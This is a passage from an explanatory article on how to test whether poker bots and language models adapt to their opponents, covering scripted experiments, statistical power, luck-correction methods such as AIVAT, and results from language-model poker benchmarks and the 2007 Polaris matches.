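The tester writes two scripts, which are programs that play by a simple fixed rule. Both check whenever they can and call any bet before the river, so many hands reach the river. If the bot bets on the river, one script always folds and the other always calls.

1. Reset the bot's memory. With a program on one's own computer, this means starting from a copy made before its first hand. With an online bot, a new account is the nearest equivalent, though the site may still recognise the player.
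2. Choose the test situation, for example a river where the script has checked and the pot is 10 big blinds.
3. Let the bot play a learning stretch, say 1,000 hands, against the script that always folds to river bets.
4. Keep the same script running and record whether the bot bets each time the test situation comes up.
5. Reset the bot, repeat steps 3 and 4 with the script that always calls, and compare the two betting rates.

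The scripts play identically until the bot has made its river decision, so the bot can't tell from the current hand which one it is facing. The tester also doesn't need a separate neutral opponent for step 4, which would add hands that dilute the record. StratFormer's network, for instance, can look back over only about 375 hands, although its running statistics cover more.

The tester should count the bot's bets rather than its revealed bluffs, because the bot shows its bluffs only to the script that calls. If a log shows all of the bot's cards, the tester can count the bluffs directly.

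The procedure is worth trying first on a program that certainly adapts. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a rock-paper-scissors bot that Brockbank and Vul had used against people. The bot counts how often the player does each of three things: repeat their last move, switch to the move that beats it, or switch to the move that loses to it. It predicts that the player will do whichever has been most common, and plays the move that beats the predicted move.

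Suppose one script always plays rock, and another cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. Within a few rounds, whenever the script has just played rock, the bot will play paper against the first script and scissors against the second. A tester who only counted the bot's moves against the cycling script would find a third of each, the same as for a balanced player. To see the change, the tester has to compare the bot's moves in the same situation against both scripts.

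### Controls

An update to the program or a timer in it could also produce a difference between the two runs, so the test needs controls.

The simplest control is a copy of the bot with an empty memory. The tester puts it through the test situation repeatedly, resetting its memory after each recorded decision, to measure the bot's starting rate. Measuring this rate before and after the main runs also shows whether the program itself has changed.

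The next control is to have one copy of the bot play the folding script and then the calling script, without a reset in between, while another copy plays them in the reverse order. The table shows how often four hypothetical bots would bluff with worthless hands.

| Kind of bot | Folding script, met first | Calling script, met second | Calling script, met first | Folding script, met second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
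| Fixed and balanced | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bluffs more after a set number of hands | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Keeps a record for each opponent | 70% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Pools the hands of all opponents | 70% | Falls gradually from 70% | 30% | Rises gradually from 30% |

A tester who runs the scripts in only one order could mistake the bot's timer for a reaction to the calling script. Running them in both orders exposes the timer, because the bot bluffs more against whichever script comes second.

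The last control is to give the bot a memory of a different opponent. The tester copies the memory of the bot that played the folding script into a bot that now faces the calling script, and reloads it before each decision the tester records. If the bot uses its memory, it will bluff as if it were facing the folding script.

Removing the record is easier than swapping it, but it can change more than the bot's information. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of a Claude language model play 100-hand sessions of hold'em against each other, with or without a file for notes that lasted from hand to hand. Players with the file followed a standard tight-aggressive style in 67% of their decisions before the flop, compared with 79% for players without it, and the rate was lower in all five sessions with the file than in any of the five without it. But players without the file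 were also told not to write notes, and Lin and Hou acknowledge that this difference in instructions could explain part of the result. Two bots with swapped records have the same instructions and the same amount of text to read, so only the content differs.

The same experiment shows how much a player's behaviour can seem to change without memory. Lin and Hou measured how far each player's raising, bet sizes and folding shifted after it first wrote down a description of an opponent. The average shift was 0.51 on their combined scale. For players without memory, they split the session at an arbitrary point and found a shift of 0.27, more than half as large.

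### How many hands the test needs

Suppose a fresh bot bluffs with 50% of its worthless river hands, and the same bot bluffs with 70% after meeting the folding script. Testers usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. This means that a bot that hasn't changed will look as if it has only one time in twenty, and that the test will detect a real change of the expected size four times in five. For two rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p̄, the number of observations needed in each condition is

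n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the two terms in the brackets are about 1.36 and 0.57. The square of their sum is 3.72, and dividing by 0.04 gives 93 worthless hands per condition.

If the bot's cards stay hidden, the tester sees only how often it bets. In the river game, half of the hands are unbeatable and the bot always bets them, so its betting rate is 75% when it bluffs half the time and 85% when it bluffs 70% of the time. The difference to detect is now 10 points instead of 20, and the formula gives 250 river spots per condition. If the test situation comes up once in 20 hands, the tester needs 5,000 hands of hold'em against each opponent.

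The test needs far fewer hands if it compares the bot's play against the two scripts, rather than its play against one script with a fresh bot's play. Suppose a fresh bot bluffs 50% of the time, and the bot comes to bluff 70% of the time against the folding script and 30% against the calling script. The gap between the scripts is then 40 points, twice the gap between either script and the fresh bot.

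| Comparison | What the tester sees | Rates | Needed per condition | Hold'em hands per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh bot and folding script | The bot's cards | 50% and 70% | 93 worthless hands | 3,720 |
| Fresh bot and folding script | Only its bets | 75% and 85% | 250 river spots | 5,000 |
| Calling and folding scripts | The bot's cards | 30% and 70% | 24 worthless hands | 960 |
| Calling and folding scripts | Only its bets | 65% and 85% | 73 river spots | 1,460 |

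These figures exclude the learning stretch. They also treat every decision as independent, although all the decisions in one run depend on the same record. If a portfolio bot happened to win a few big pots early on with one of its strategies, it might keep using that strategy for the rest of the run, and 250 decisions would then reflect one piece of luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues dealt with this in their language-model matches by calculating margins of error from 100-hand blocks instead of individual hands.

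A tester can do the same by splitting the hands over several runs, each starting from a reset. If the bot bets more often in every run against the folding script than in any run against the calling script, the tester needs no formula. With five runs per script, luck alone would separate the groups this completely, in either direction, 2 times in 252, or 0.8% of the time. The chance is 3% with four runs per script and 10% with three, so reaching 5% significance this way takes at least four.

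### Find out what kind of change it is

If the bot's play changes with the opponent, the next thing to check is whether it changes in the profitable direction. A bot that models its opponents should bluff more after playing against the folding script and less after playing against the calling script. Bluffing with 70% of worthless hands earns 0.85 per deal against the folding script, compared with 0.75 for balanced play, but only 0.65 against the calling script. A bot that bluffs more after both scripts is reacting to something other than how often they fold.

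A bot can also act on a wrong reading of its opponent. Lin and Hou checked 56 of their players' descriptions of opponents against how those opponents had played, and 55% pointed in the right direction, which is no better than chance. This may be partly because all three players were copies of the same model and gave each other little to detect. Scripts avoid this problem because the tester knows exactly what the opponent's mistake is.

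The transfer test shows whether the bot has learned about one opponent or about everybody. After the folding script, the bot plays a new opponent under a new name, without a reset. The new opponent should call about half of pot-sized river bets, since in the river game this leaves the bettor nothing to exploit. If the bot immediately returns to its starting rate, it keeps a separate record for each opponent. If the higher rate persists, it applies what it learned to everyone. The bot quickly builds up a record of each new opponent, so the tester should use many new names for a few hands each.

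If a change in the bot's play persists against every opponent, it may be a repair, like the ones Libratus made overnight, or an exploit used on the wrong people. Repairs bring a bot closer to balance, so they cost it nothing against good players. A bot that keeps bluffing with 70% of its worthless hands has moved away from balance, and a newcomer who always calls would earn 0.10 more per deal from it than from a balanced bot.

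The reversal test changes the script in the middle of a match while keeping the opponent's name. The number of hands the bot takes to readjust gives a rough idea of how long its memory is. The rock-paper-scissors bot from *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* counts every round equally, so if the script repeats its move for 100 rounds and then starts cycling, the bot begins to change its prediction only after another 100 rounds, when its counts of repeats and cycles are level. A tester who stopped 50 rounds after the switch would wrongly conclude that the bot's first adaptation was permanent.

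Repeating the reversal test with a longer first stretch distinguishes a bot that counts every hand from one that looks only at recent hands. If the first stretch lasts 400 rounds instead of 100, the first bot will take about four times as long to change back, while the second will take about as long as before. A change that repairs a flaw in the bot's own strategy shouldn't reverse at all.

### Does the change pay?

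To find out whether adapting earns the bot money, the tester compares the bot with a frozen version that can't use its record. In hold'em this takes far more hands than detecting a change in play. Johanson puts the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em at 6,000 mbb. At that figure, detecting a gain of 50 mbb/hand takes about 226,000 hands with each version. Playing the same cards with both versions removes some of the luck, so fewer hands are needed.

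Such a test can easily be too small. Singla and colleagues compared language models with and without notes over ten paired sessions. Judging by their published test statistics, they needed between 22 and 27 for an 80% chance of detecting effects of the size they measured. The number needed may be even higher, because effect estimates from ten sessions can easily be too large.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which measures whether AI systems built on language models improve with experience, includes the published test closest to the one described here. Its poker task is a 120-hand match of heads-up hold'em against scripts that always make the same decision in the same situation. A "calling station" calls every bet, a "loose-aggressive" script bets with a wide range of hands, and a "fit-or-fold" script continues only with strong hands. The system plays 20 hands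 against the calling station, 30 against the loose-aggressive script, 10 against the calling station again, 35 against the fit-or-fold script and 25 against the loose-aggressive script again. Repeating the first two opponents tests whether the system remembers them and adjusts faster the second time.

Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its record of earlier hands and without it, so that it played every hand as if it were the first. They call the difference in winnings the gain. The table shows seven of their twelve systems, with winnings in big blinds over the whole match.

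| System | With the record | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, a coding agent | 343.0 | 284.5 | +58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading all earlier hands | 76.4 | 43.5 | +32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading all earlier hands | 339.9 | 316.7 | +23.2 |
| GPT-5.4, reading all earlier hands | 95.8 | 133.6 | −37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reading all earlier hands | 116.7 | 157.7 | −41.0 |
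| Gemini 3 Flash, reading all earlier hands | 94.8 | 196.8 | −102.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading its own notes | 115.4 | 317.0 | −201.6 |

The scripted opponents made enormous mistakes. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew the scripts, but not the hidden cards, would have won 9.49 big blinds per hand, or about 1,140 in all. The best system won less than a third of that, and five of the twelve systems did worse with their record than without it.

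It is hard to tell whether any of the gains are real, because Asawa and colleagues averaged five matches with the record but ran the version without it only once. Their margins of error leave out the luck in that one run. Without a record, the winnings of the five systems built on GPT-5.4 ranged from 64.5 to 141.9. Differences between the systems explain part of this spread, but the spread is wider than the largest gain in the test.

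An unlucky baseline can't explain the loss of 201.6, however. Sonnet 4.6 won between 284.5 and 317.0 without a record in all three systems that used it, but only 115.4 with the notes in this one. The notes clearly changed how the model played, so this system adapts, but it wins less as a result.

Asawa and colleagues' test measures only winnings, so it can't show which decisions changed. The stages are also too short to measure changes in specific decisions. If a river test situation comes up once in 20 hands, the first stage against the calling station would contain only one.

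### How the test can go wrong

A script may be too mild to make the bot react. Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer against opponents of different strengths, and it earned no more than balanced play against any of the three that were hardest to exploit. The tester should therefore begin with extreme scripts, then use milder ones to find out how large a mistake must be before the bot reacts. One extreme script for hold'em folds every hand to a river bet, even unbeatable ones. Folding an unbeatable hand counts as a gift, so even a bot that exploits opponents only when it is safe has a reason to respond.

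The script may also make mistakes that the bot doesn't adapt to. One bot that Bard describes from the 2013 competition played a balanced strategy until its opponent had made minimum bets in at least 1% of hands, then switched to a strategy that handled such bets better. The two scripts in the procedure never bet, so this bot would play the same strategy against both and appear not to adapt.

A portfolio bot can respond only with the strategies it has. In the 2014 no-limit competition, Bard's portfolio bot won 181 mbb/hand from a program called PijaiBot, while the balanced bot from the same university won 544. Bard suggests that the portfolio may not have covered enough kinds of opponent. A test that used only a script like PijaiBot might therefore find no useful adjustment, even if the bot adapts to other opponents. Using several different scripts makes this less likely. Murgoci and colleagues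 published the exact action probabilities of all their training and test opponents, 14 for Kuhn poker and 20 for Leduc hold'em, so testers of bots for those games can reuse them.

A bot that adapts may show no change if the learning stretch is too short. Li and Huang's bot needed thousands of hands to react to some opponents, and other bots wait for a set number of hands or try to adapt only late in the match. If a bot shows no change after 1,000 hands, the tester should repeat the test with a stretch several times as long before concluding that it doesn't adapt.

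A scripted opponent may rarely reach the situation being tested. One of Murgoci and colleagues' Leduc scripts folds to 95% of bets at every stage. A hold'em script like that would seldom see the river against a bot that bets early, so the tester would collect almost no river decisions. The scripts in the procedure therefore call every bet before the river. Even so, the bot may change its own play on earlier streets and reach the river with different hands. If its betting rate changes, the tester should also check whether it reaches the test situation as often as before.

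A tester can also find a change that isn't there. Comparing 20 situations at 5% significance gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the bot never changes. To avoid this, the tester can choose a single situation in advance or require 0.25% significance in each of the 20. With the stricter threshold, detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes 178 worthless hands per condition instead of 93. A third option is to look through many situations in one set of runs, then test only the one with the largest change in new runs. The tester should also fix the number of hands beforehand, because stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces more false alarms.

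### What a null result rules out

Suppose the bot bluffs with exactly half of its 93 worthless hands against each script. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the bot could still be bluffing 10 points more often against the folding script, and the test would probably have missed it. If the bot's cards are hidden, 250 river spots per condition give a margin of about 8 points on the betting rate, which corresponds to 15 points on the bluffing rate. Narrowing the margin on the bluffing rate to 5 points takes about 770 worthless hands per condition.

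A null result therefore sets a limit on how much the bot adapts under the test's conditions. A careful tester would report, for example, that "after 1,000 hands against either script, the bot's bluffing rate in this river situation differed by less than 15 percentage points". Testing more scripts, longer learning stretches and more situations extends the limit to more cases, but never to every possible record of play.

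## Judge from match records alone

Often nobody can reset a bot or choose its opponents, and the only evidence is a log of hands already played. The log can still show whether the bot adapts, but the analyst has to look at how often the bot took each action, because its winnings depend too much on luck.

### Why winnings say little

In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured the luck in heads-up no-limit hold'em by having a roughly balanced bot play a million hands against itself. The result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 26 chips, or 13 big blinds. If σ is this standard deviation and n the number of hands, the 95% margin of error on a win rate, in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), is

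margin = 1.96 × σ × 100 / √n

With σ = 13, the margin is 255 bb/100 after 100 hands, 81 after 1,000 and 25 after 10,000. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at around 5 bb/100, and narrowing the margin to that size takes about 260,000 hands. In 2015, Claudico lost to professionals by just over 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. The margin for that many hands is 9.0 bb/100, and Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

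Published tests of language models sometimes use far fewer hands. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine models played 100 hands each against Slumbot, a strong near-balanced bot. GPT-5-mini did best, winning 236 bb/100, but that is within the margin of error of zero. In *Game Arena*, the same model lost 94.9 bb/100 to other language models over 180,000 hands.

Detecting a change in a bot's win rate is harder still, because luck affects both periods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ big blinds per hand, the analyst needs

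n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

hands in each period. A change of 10 bb/100, or 0.1 big blinds per hand, is twice a strong professional's whole win rate, but finding it takes about 265,000 hands before the change and as many after it. Even then, the analyst would know only that the results had changed. The opponent might simply have started to play worse.

### Taking the luck out

Organisers can remove part of the luck by running a duplicate match. In 2008, pairs of professionals played Polaris at limit hold'em, and each partner received the cards that the bot held against the other. The CPRG, the University of Alberta group that built Polaris, published each pair's results. In one session, Matt Hawrilenko won $199,500 and his partner IJay Palansky lost $174,000. Together they finished $25,500 ahead, so most of the difference between them came from the cards. This method requires control over the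 deck, so it can't be used on logs from ordinary online games.

Other methods correct the results for the luck of the cards afterwards. After each card, MIVAT compares the estimated value of the player's position with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. MIVAT can use estimates from any source, whereas an earlier version, DIVAT, needs a complete strategy for every player to produce them. AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of any player whose exact probabilities are known.

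In the river game, an unbeatable hand is worth 1.5 to the bettor against a balanced caller, and a worthless hand is worth 0. The average is 0.75, so being dealt the unbeatable hand counts as 0.75 of good luck. When the caller folds or calls, the correction is the difference between the bettor's result from that choice and the bettor's average result against the caller's 50–50 mix.

| What happened | Bettor's result | Correction for the cards | Correction for the caller's choice | Adjusted result |
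|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbeatable hand, bet, call | 2 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Unbeatable hand, bet, fold | 1 | −0.75 | +0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worthless hand, bluff, call | −1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | 0.75 |
| Worthless hand, bluff, fold | 1 | +0.75 | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| Worthless hand, check | 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unbeatable hand, check | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first five rows all come to 0.75, so no luck is left in them. The last row is lower because checking an unbeatable hand is a mistake that costs half a unit. In hold'em the estimates are never this good, but the method still removes much of the luck. The table below gives the standard deviations that Burch and colleagues measured and the number of hands needed to detect a change of 10 bb/100. Imaginary observations, which Bard's bots also used, account for the other hands a player could have held.

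| Method | What the analyst must know | Standard deviation per hand, in big blinds | Hands needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The results | 13.0 | 265,000 |
| MIVAT | Also the cards, and an estimate of what each position is worth | 10.6 | 176,000 |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | Also one player's exact probabilities | 8.0 | 100,000 |
| AIVAT | The same | 4.0 | 25,000 |

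Correcting for luck can turn a win into a loss. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a near-balanced bot from a company that makes poker training software. GPT-5.4 won 29.05 bb/100, but averaging over all the hands the bot could have held reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting the 9.59 it gained from lucky cards and the 13.77 it gained from lucky choices by the bot left a loss of 17.84. The opposite happened to Pluribus. It lost chips overall in its match against five professionals, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, and its published win of 48 mbb/hand is an AIVAT estimate.

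Kim and Sandholm also show how an analyst could abuse these methods. After seeing the results of the 10,000-hand Pluribus match, they chose estimates of what each position was worth. With one set of estimates, all 14 players in their table won more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible because the players were winning chips from one another. With other sets, they could "prove" that the same player had won and had lost. Anyone using MIVAT or AIVAT should therefore fix the estimates before looking at the data.

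### How adapting interferes with these methods

AIVAT is guaranteed to be right on average only if the analyst knows the probabilities the bot used in each hand, and those change if the bot adapts. Suppose the caller in the river game has learned to call every bet, but the analyst still assumes it calls half the time. A bettor who bluffs with every worthless hand now actually averages 0.50. Both rows of the first table that end in a call still come to 0.75, so the analysis would hide everything the caller gained by adapting.

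Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it also weights hands by the bot's probabilities. Only the bot's operator could record these at each decision. An analyst without them can correct only for the cards, and Kim and Sandholm note that AIVAT then reduces to MIVAT.

Duplicate matches still give fair results when players adapt, but they cancel less luck. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had two models play each sequence of 100 deals twice, with the seats exchanged. They note that the two matches diverge as the models take different actions and form different impressions of each other. Suppose one model receives a pair of aces in hand 80, and its opponent receives the same aces in the mirrored match. If both win 20 big blinds, the luck cancels. But if one bets small and wins 10 because its opponent has been folding to large bets, while the other wins 60 from an opponent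 that has been calling loosely, a difference of 50 remains. That difference reflects both skill and luck in the earlier hands that shaped each model's impression.

### Compare the same situation

How often a bot takes an action is much easier to measure than how much it wins. In the scripted test, where a river decision came up once every 20 hands, 5,000 hands per condition were enough to detect a change in bluffing from 50% to 70%. Detecting a change of 10 bb/100 in the bot's winnings takes about 50 times as many hands.

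The analyst should choose the situation before looking at the results and define it by everything the bot could see: its seat, the stacks, the shared cards, the betting so far and the exact size of any bet it faces. If the log shows the bot's own cards, the analyst should match these too. The analyst should then group the hands by what the bot had seen of its opponent and compare how often it took the action in each group. Because luck can affect a whole session, the analyst should compare sessions, as the scripted test compares runs.

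Changes in a bot's play can be detected in fewer hands when the situation is common. In heads-up play, a bot makes the opening decision from the small blind in every second hand, so 1,000 hands contain 500 of them. If it usually raises 85% of the time, a gap of about 4.4 percentage points between two sessions of that length would be statistically significant. The same sessions would contain only 50 river decisions each, so with a usual betting rate of 75%, the gap would have to be about 17 points. In the river game, the bot would have to change its bluffing rate by 34 points to produce a gap that large.

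Matching matters because a fixed bot's overall frequencies change when its opponent's play changes. A balanced caller in the river game calls half of all pot-sized bets and two-thirds of half-pot bets. If a person switches from the larger bet to the smaller one, the bot's overall calling rate rises from 50% to 67%. The bot still calls each bet size as often as before, but the person may conclude that it has learned to call their bluffs.

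A chance streak can cause a more subtle error. Suppose a balanced bot bluffs with half of its worthless hands on average. Over any given five worthless hands, it has about a 19% chance of bluffing with four or five. If the person notices such a streak and starts to call more, the bot's return to its usual rate can look like a response to the calls. The analyst should leave out the hands that led the person to change and compare hands from before the streak with hands from after it.

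A person who starts to call more also sees more bluffs, so the analyst should count bluffs as a share of called bets, not per hand played. In 100 deals of the river game, a balanced bettor shows about five bluffs to a person who calls 20% of bets and 20 to a person who calls 80%, but bluffs make up a third of the called bets in both cases.

A bot's play may change because its program was updated while the matches were being recorded. Singla and colleagues report that the language models in *Poker Arena* changed versions during the 27 days of data collection. If a log covers several opponents, the analyst can check whether the bot's play changed against all of them at about the same time, as it would after an update. A bot that keeps a record of each opponent should instead change at different times and in different directions.

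Anyone who searches a log for patterns will find some by chance, as the professionals who played Libratus probably did. An analyst who can't run new matches can look for patterns in half of the sessions and test the strongest one on the other half.

*Poker Arena* shows what can go wrong without matching. Part of its score for reading opponents measures how much a model's mix of folds, checks, calls, bets and raises differs from one opponent to another, from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no action in common. A fixed bot that checks whenever it can and calls half of the bets it faces would only call and fold against an opponent who always bets, and only check against one who always checks. It would score 1 on this measure without adapting.

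The adaptability score has a similar problem. It compares a model's play in successive groups of five hands, but the blinds rose after each group. Five hands are also far too few, because even for a player who always enters 30% of pots, the share entered in a group of five has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. All seven models scored within 0.024 of one another.

Analysts can practice on logs from bots of known design. *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories* (2025) contains about 279 million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which included both balanced and adaptive bots. An analyst could first apply a method to a bot known to be fixed and count how often the method wrongly labels it adaptive.

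### Language models in Game Arena

*Game Arena* is the largest of the language-model tests described here, and its designers wanted it to test whether models adapt. Google wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that models must adapt to their opponents' playing styles. Ten models available in February 2026 played 20,000 hands against each of the others, 900,000 in total. The models could read all previous hands in each 100-hand block, which favored adapting. The table shows their results and three averages that describe their play before the flop.

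| Model | Win rate, bb/100 | 95% interval | Raises first from the small blind | Folds the big blind to a raise | Reraises from the big blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 87% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 89% | 14% | 16% |
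| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 72% | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 98% | 21% | 18% |

The sample is large enough to show that GPT-5.2 was the strongest player in this group. It won more than half of its matches against every opponent. But a player with a fixed strategy would get the same result if it made fewer mistakes than its opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's success with frequent reraises mainly to exploiting weaker opponents, but a model that reraised this often against everyone, from the first hand, would exploit those opponents too.

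The averages don't settle the question either, because they combine nine opponents. An average can also hide a difference in play. In Lin and Hou's experiment, Claude players entered 35–36% of pots with or without a file for notes, but those with the file departed from a standard style more often in which hands they played.

The poker results in *Game Arena* don't include a run in which the models played without the record of earlier hands. Murgoci and colleagues ran this kind of control for AlphaExploitem. Early in training, the bot earned about the same with or without access to earlier hands, but a gap opened as the network learned to use them.

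### What the released logs could show

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released the complete logs, which are unusually good for this purpose. They include both players' cards in every hand, so an analyst can match situations exactly. Every block starts without a record of earlier hands, so a model's first hands show how it plays before it has learned anything about its opponent.

One good way to look for adaptation is to examine how a model in the big blind responds to a raise. GPT-5 mini raised 98% of its hands from the small blind and Gemini 3 Pro only 53%, so Gemini usually raised with stronger cards. Given the same cards and raise size, a model that adapts should come to fold less to GPT-5 mini and more to Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows how often three hypothetical models would fold.

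| Kind of model | GPT-5 mini, hands 1–10 | GPT-5 mini, hands 91–100 | Gemini 3 Pro, hands 1–10 | Gemini 3 Pro, hands 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plays more loosely as its prompt grows longer | 25% | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Adapts to each opponent | 25% | 15% | 25% | 35% |

Comparing early and late hands against GPT-5 mini alone would not distinguish the last two models. Comparing the changes against both opponents would.

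Each pair of models played 200 blocks, and a model is in the big blind for five of the last ten hands of each block. It would therefore face about 980 raises from GPT-5 mini and 530 from Gemini 3 Pro in hands 91–100, and similar numbers in hands 1–10. The difference between the two changes in the table is 20 percentage points, and its margin of error would be about 6.5 points if the decisions were independent. The real margin, calculated from whole blocks, would be wider.

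The logs are much less useful for finding out whether adapting helped a player win more. In 200 blocks against one opponent, the first ten hands of each block total only 2,000, as do the last ten. By the formula above, the margin of error on the difference between the two win rates would be about 81 bb/100, or 27 with all nine opponents combined. Also, if both players adapted equally well, neither would win more as the block went on.

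Measuring the gain would require rerunning the matches without showing the model the earlier hands. The prompts and game software are public, so outsiders could do this for any model that its maker still offers. They could also take single decisions from the logs and ask the model to make each one again with its real record, with no record, and with a different opponent's record. This would amount to the memory swap in the scripted test, without needing new matches.

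### What models write about their opponents

The *Game Arena* logs also include the models' written reasoning. If a model writes that its opponent folds too often and then bluffs, that doesn't prove it adapted, because it might have bluffed with that hand anyway. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a "knowing-doing" gap, in which a model's actions don't follow from its own reasoning. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions", studies models that play a fixed opponent repeatedly and have to work out the opponent's habits from its past moves.

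The written reasoning can also be wrong about the cards. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, the best model in their test, misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

Lin and Hou counted bluffs that a player justified by what it expected a particular opponent to do. These occurred in 18.2% of hands when players had both strategy advice and a file for notes, and never when players had no file. However, a player that keeps no record of its opponents has little basis for writing such a justification, so the comparison shows a difference in what players wrote, not necessarily in how they played. Players with the file did vary their raising rates more from one opponent to another, but the margin of error on this difference included zero. Opponents whom players described more emphatically tended to play further from the table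 average, with a correlation of 0.36, which suggests that the notes contained real information.

### Tests that leave adapting out

Some recent results on language models can't show whether the models adapt. In the matches that Provost and colleagues ran, the models saw only the current hand, and their opponent, GTO Wizard AI, doesn't adjust to the people or programs it plays. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 bb/100 after the AIVAT correction, while GPT-4 lost 136. These losses measure how many plainly bad actions each model takes. Provost and colleagues say their test doesn't detect wrong frequencies, and they want to add opponent modelling so that it can.

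The experiments in *PokerSkill* (2026) have the same limit. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, with a library of poker advice to consult. Each conversation lasted only one hand, so the models could not learn from earlier hands, and any improvement over the same models without the library shows that the advice helped.

Provost and colleagues also found that language models mix their actions much less than a balanced bot does, which makes a change in their play easier to detect. If a model has raised with a certain hand 40 times out of 40 and then folds it five times in a row, the change is unlikely to be chance. The same five folds would be little evidence of a change in a bot that normally folds the hand half the time.

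### Bots on real-money sites

A player who suspects that an opponent on a real-money site is a bot has a much poorer record, which covers only the hands the player took part in and shows the opponent's cards only at showdown. Outsiders usually don't know how the bot was designed or when its operator last changed it. The operator might also run several programs under one name or play some hands in person.

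The best available check is for two or more players with different habits to pool their records and compare how the account played against each of them in the same situation over the same weeks. They can begin with decisions before the flop, which come up most often. If the account folds to one player's raises much more often than to another's, over enough hands to rule out chance, it is probably keeping separate records of them. Equal rates could mean either that the bot is fixed or that it learns from all its opponents together.

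Matching situations is harder with more than two players at the table, because each situation also includes what everyone else has done. Having only a few hands against the same person is another obstacle, as it was for Patrick. If a bot wins money from someone in a few dozen hands, luck or a fixed strategy aimed at typical players is a better explanation than adaptation to that person.

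## Play against a bot that may be adapting

Someone playing against a bot usually has no spare copy of it and no complete log, and must choose a strategy before knowing what kind of opponent it is. Professionals faced this problem in two public matches of heads-up limit hold'em against Polaris, the University of Alberta's bot.

### Polaris in 2007

Phil Laak, a well-known professional, and Ali Eslami, a computer consultant who had turned to poker, played Polaris in Vancouver in July 2007. In each of four 500-hand duplicate sessions, one of them played on stage and the other in a hotel room. The side with the higher combined total won the session, but a gap of 25 big blinds or less counted as a draw. For the first two sessions, the researchers told the players only their opponent's nickname.

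In session 1 they faced "Mr. Pink", a fixed strategy close to equilibrium. Eslami, who was explaining his thinking to the audience, wondered aloud several times whether the bot was learning from him or playing an equilibrium strategy that would not try to exploit his mistakes.

Whether a bot adapts affects how carefully its opponent has to play. Against a fixed balanced caller in the river game, a bettor can bluff always, never or anything in between and still average 0.75. If the caller may be learning, any such habit can start to lose money. People fall into these habits easily. In *How do people play against Nash opponents*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) had people play against a computer without telling them that it followed its equilibrium strategy, and only a minority played their own equilibrium strategy.

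Session 2's bot, "Mr. Orange", also played a fixed strategy. Johanson, one of the programmers, had computed it by self-play with a small bonus for winning a pot, which made the bot bet more often while still hiding what it held. Laak compared it to "a crazed, cocaine-driven maniac with an ax". He and Eslami thought it was too aggressive, but Johanson calculated that the aggression made it only 35 mbb/hand worse than perfect play in the simplified game he had solved. Johanson later found that in the full game a perfect opponent could win 227 mbb/hand from the 2008 version of Orange and 235 from the 2008 version of Pink, so the aggressive strategy was no easier to exploit than the balanced one.

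Before session 3, the researchers told the players that they would face a team of strategies that adapted to them. The researchers had used the first day's hands to pick three of ten strategies for each player, and a bandit algorithm was meant to switch among the three during play. Because of a bug, the program learned and switched only after hands that reached a showdown, so it could keep using a poor strategy through a run of folds. In session 4 the players met Mr. Pink again and knew from the nickname that it wasn't learning.

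The table combines the dollar results from the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* with estimates that Johanson made in 2016. His estimates use DIVAT and imaginary observations to remove much of the luck.

| Session | What the players knew | What they faced | Players' combined result | Polaris's estimated edge, mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
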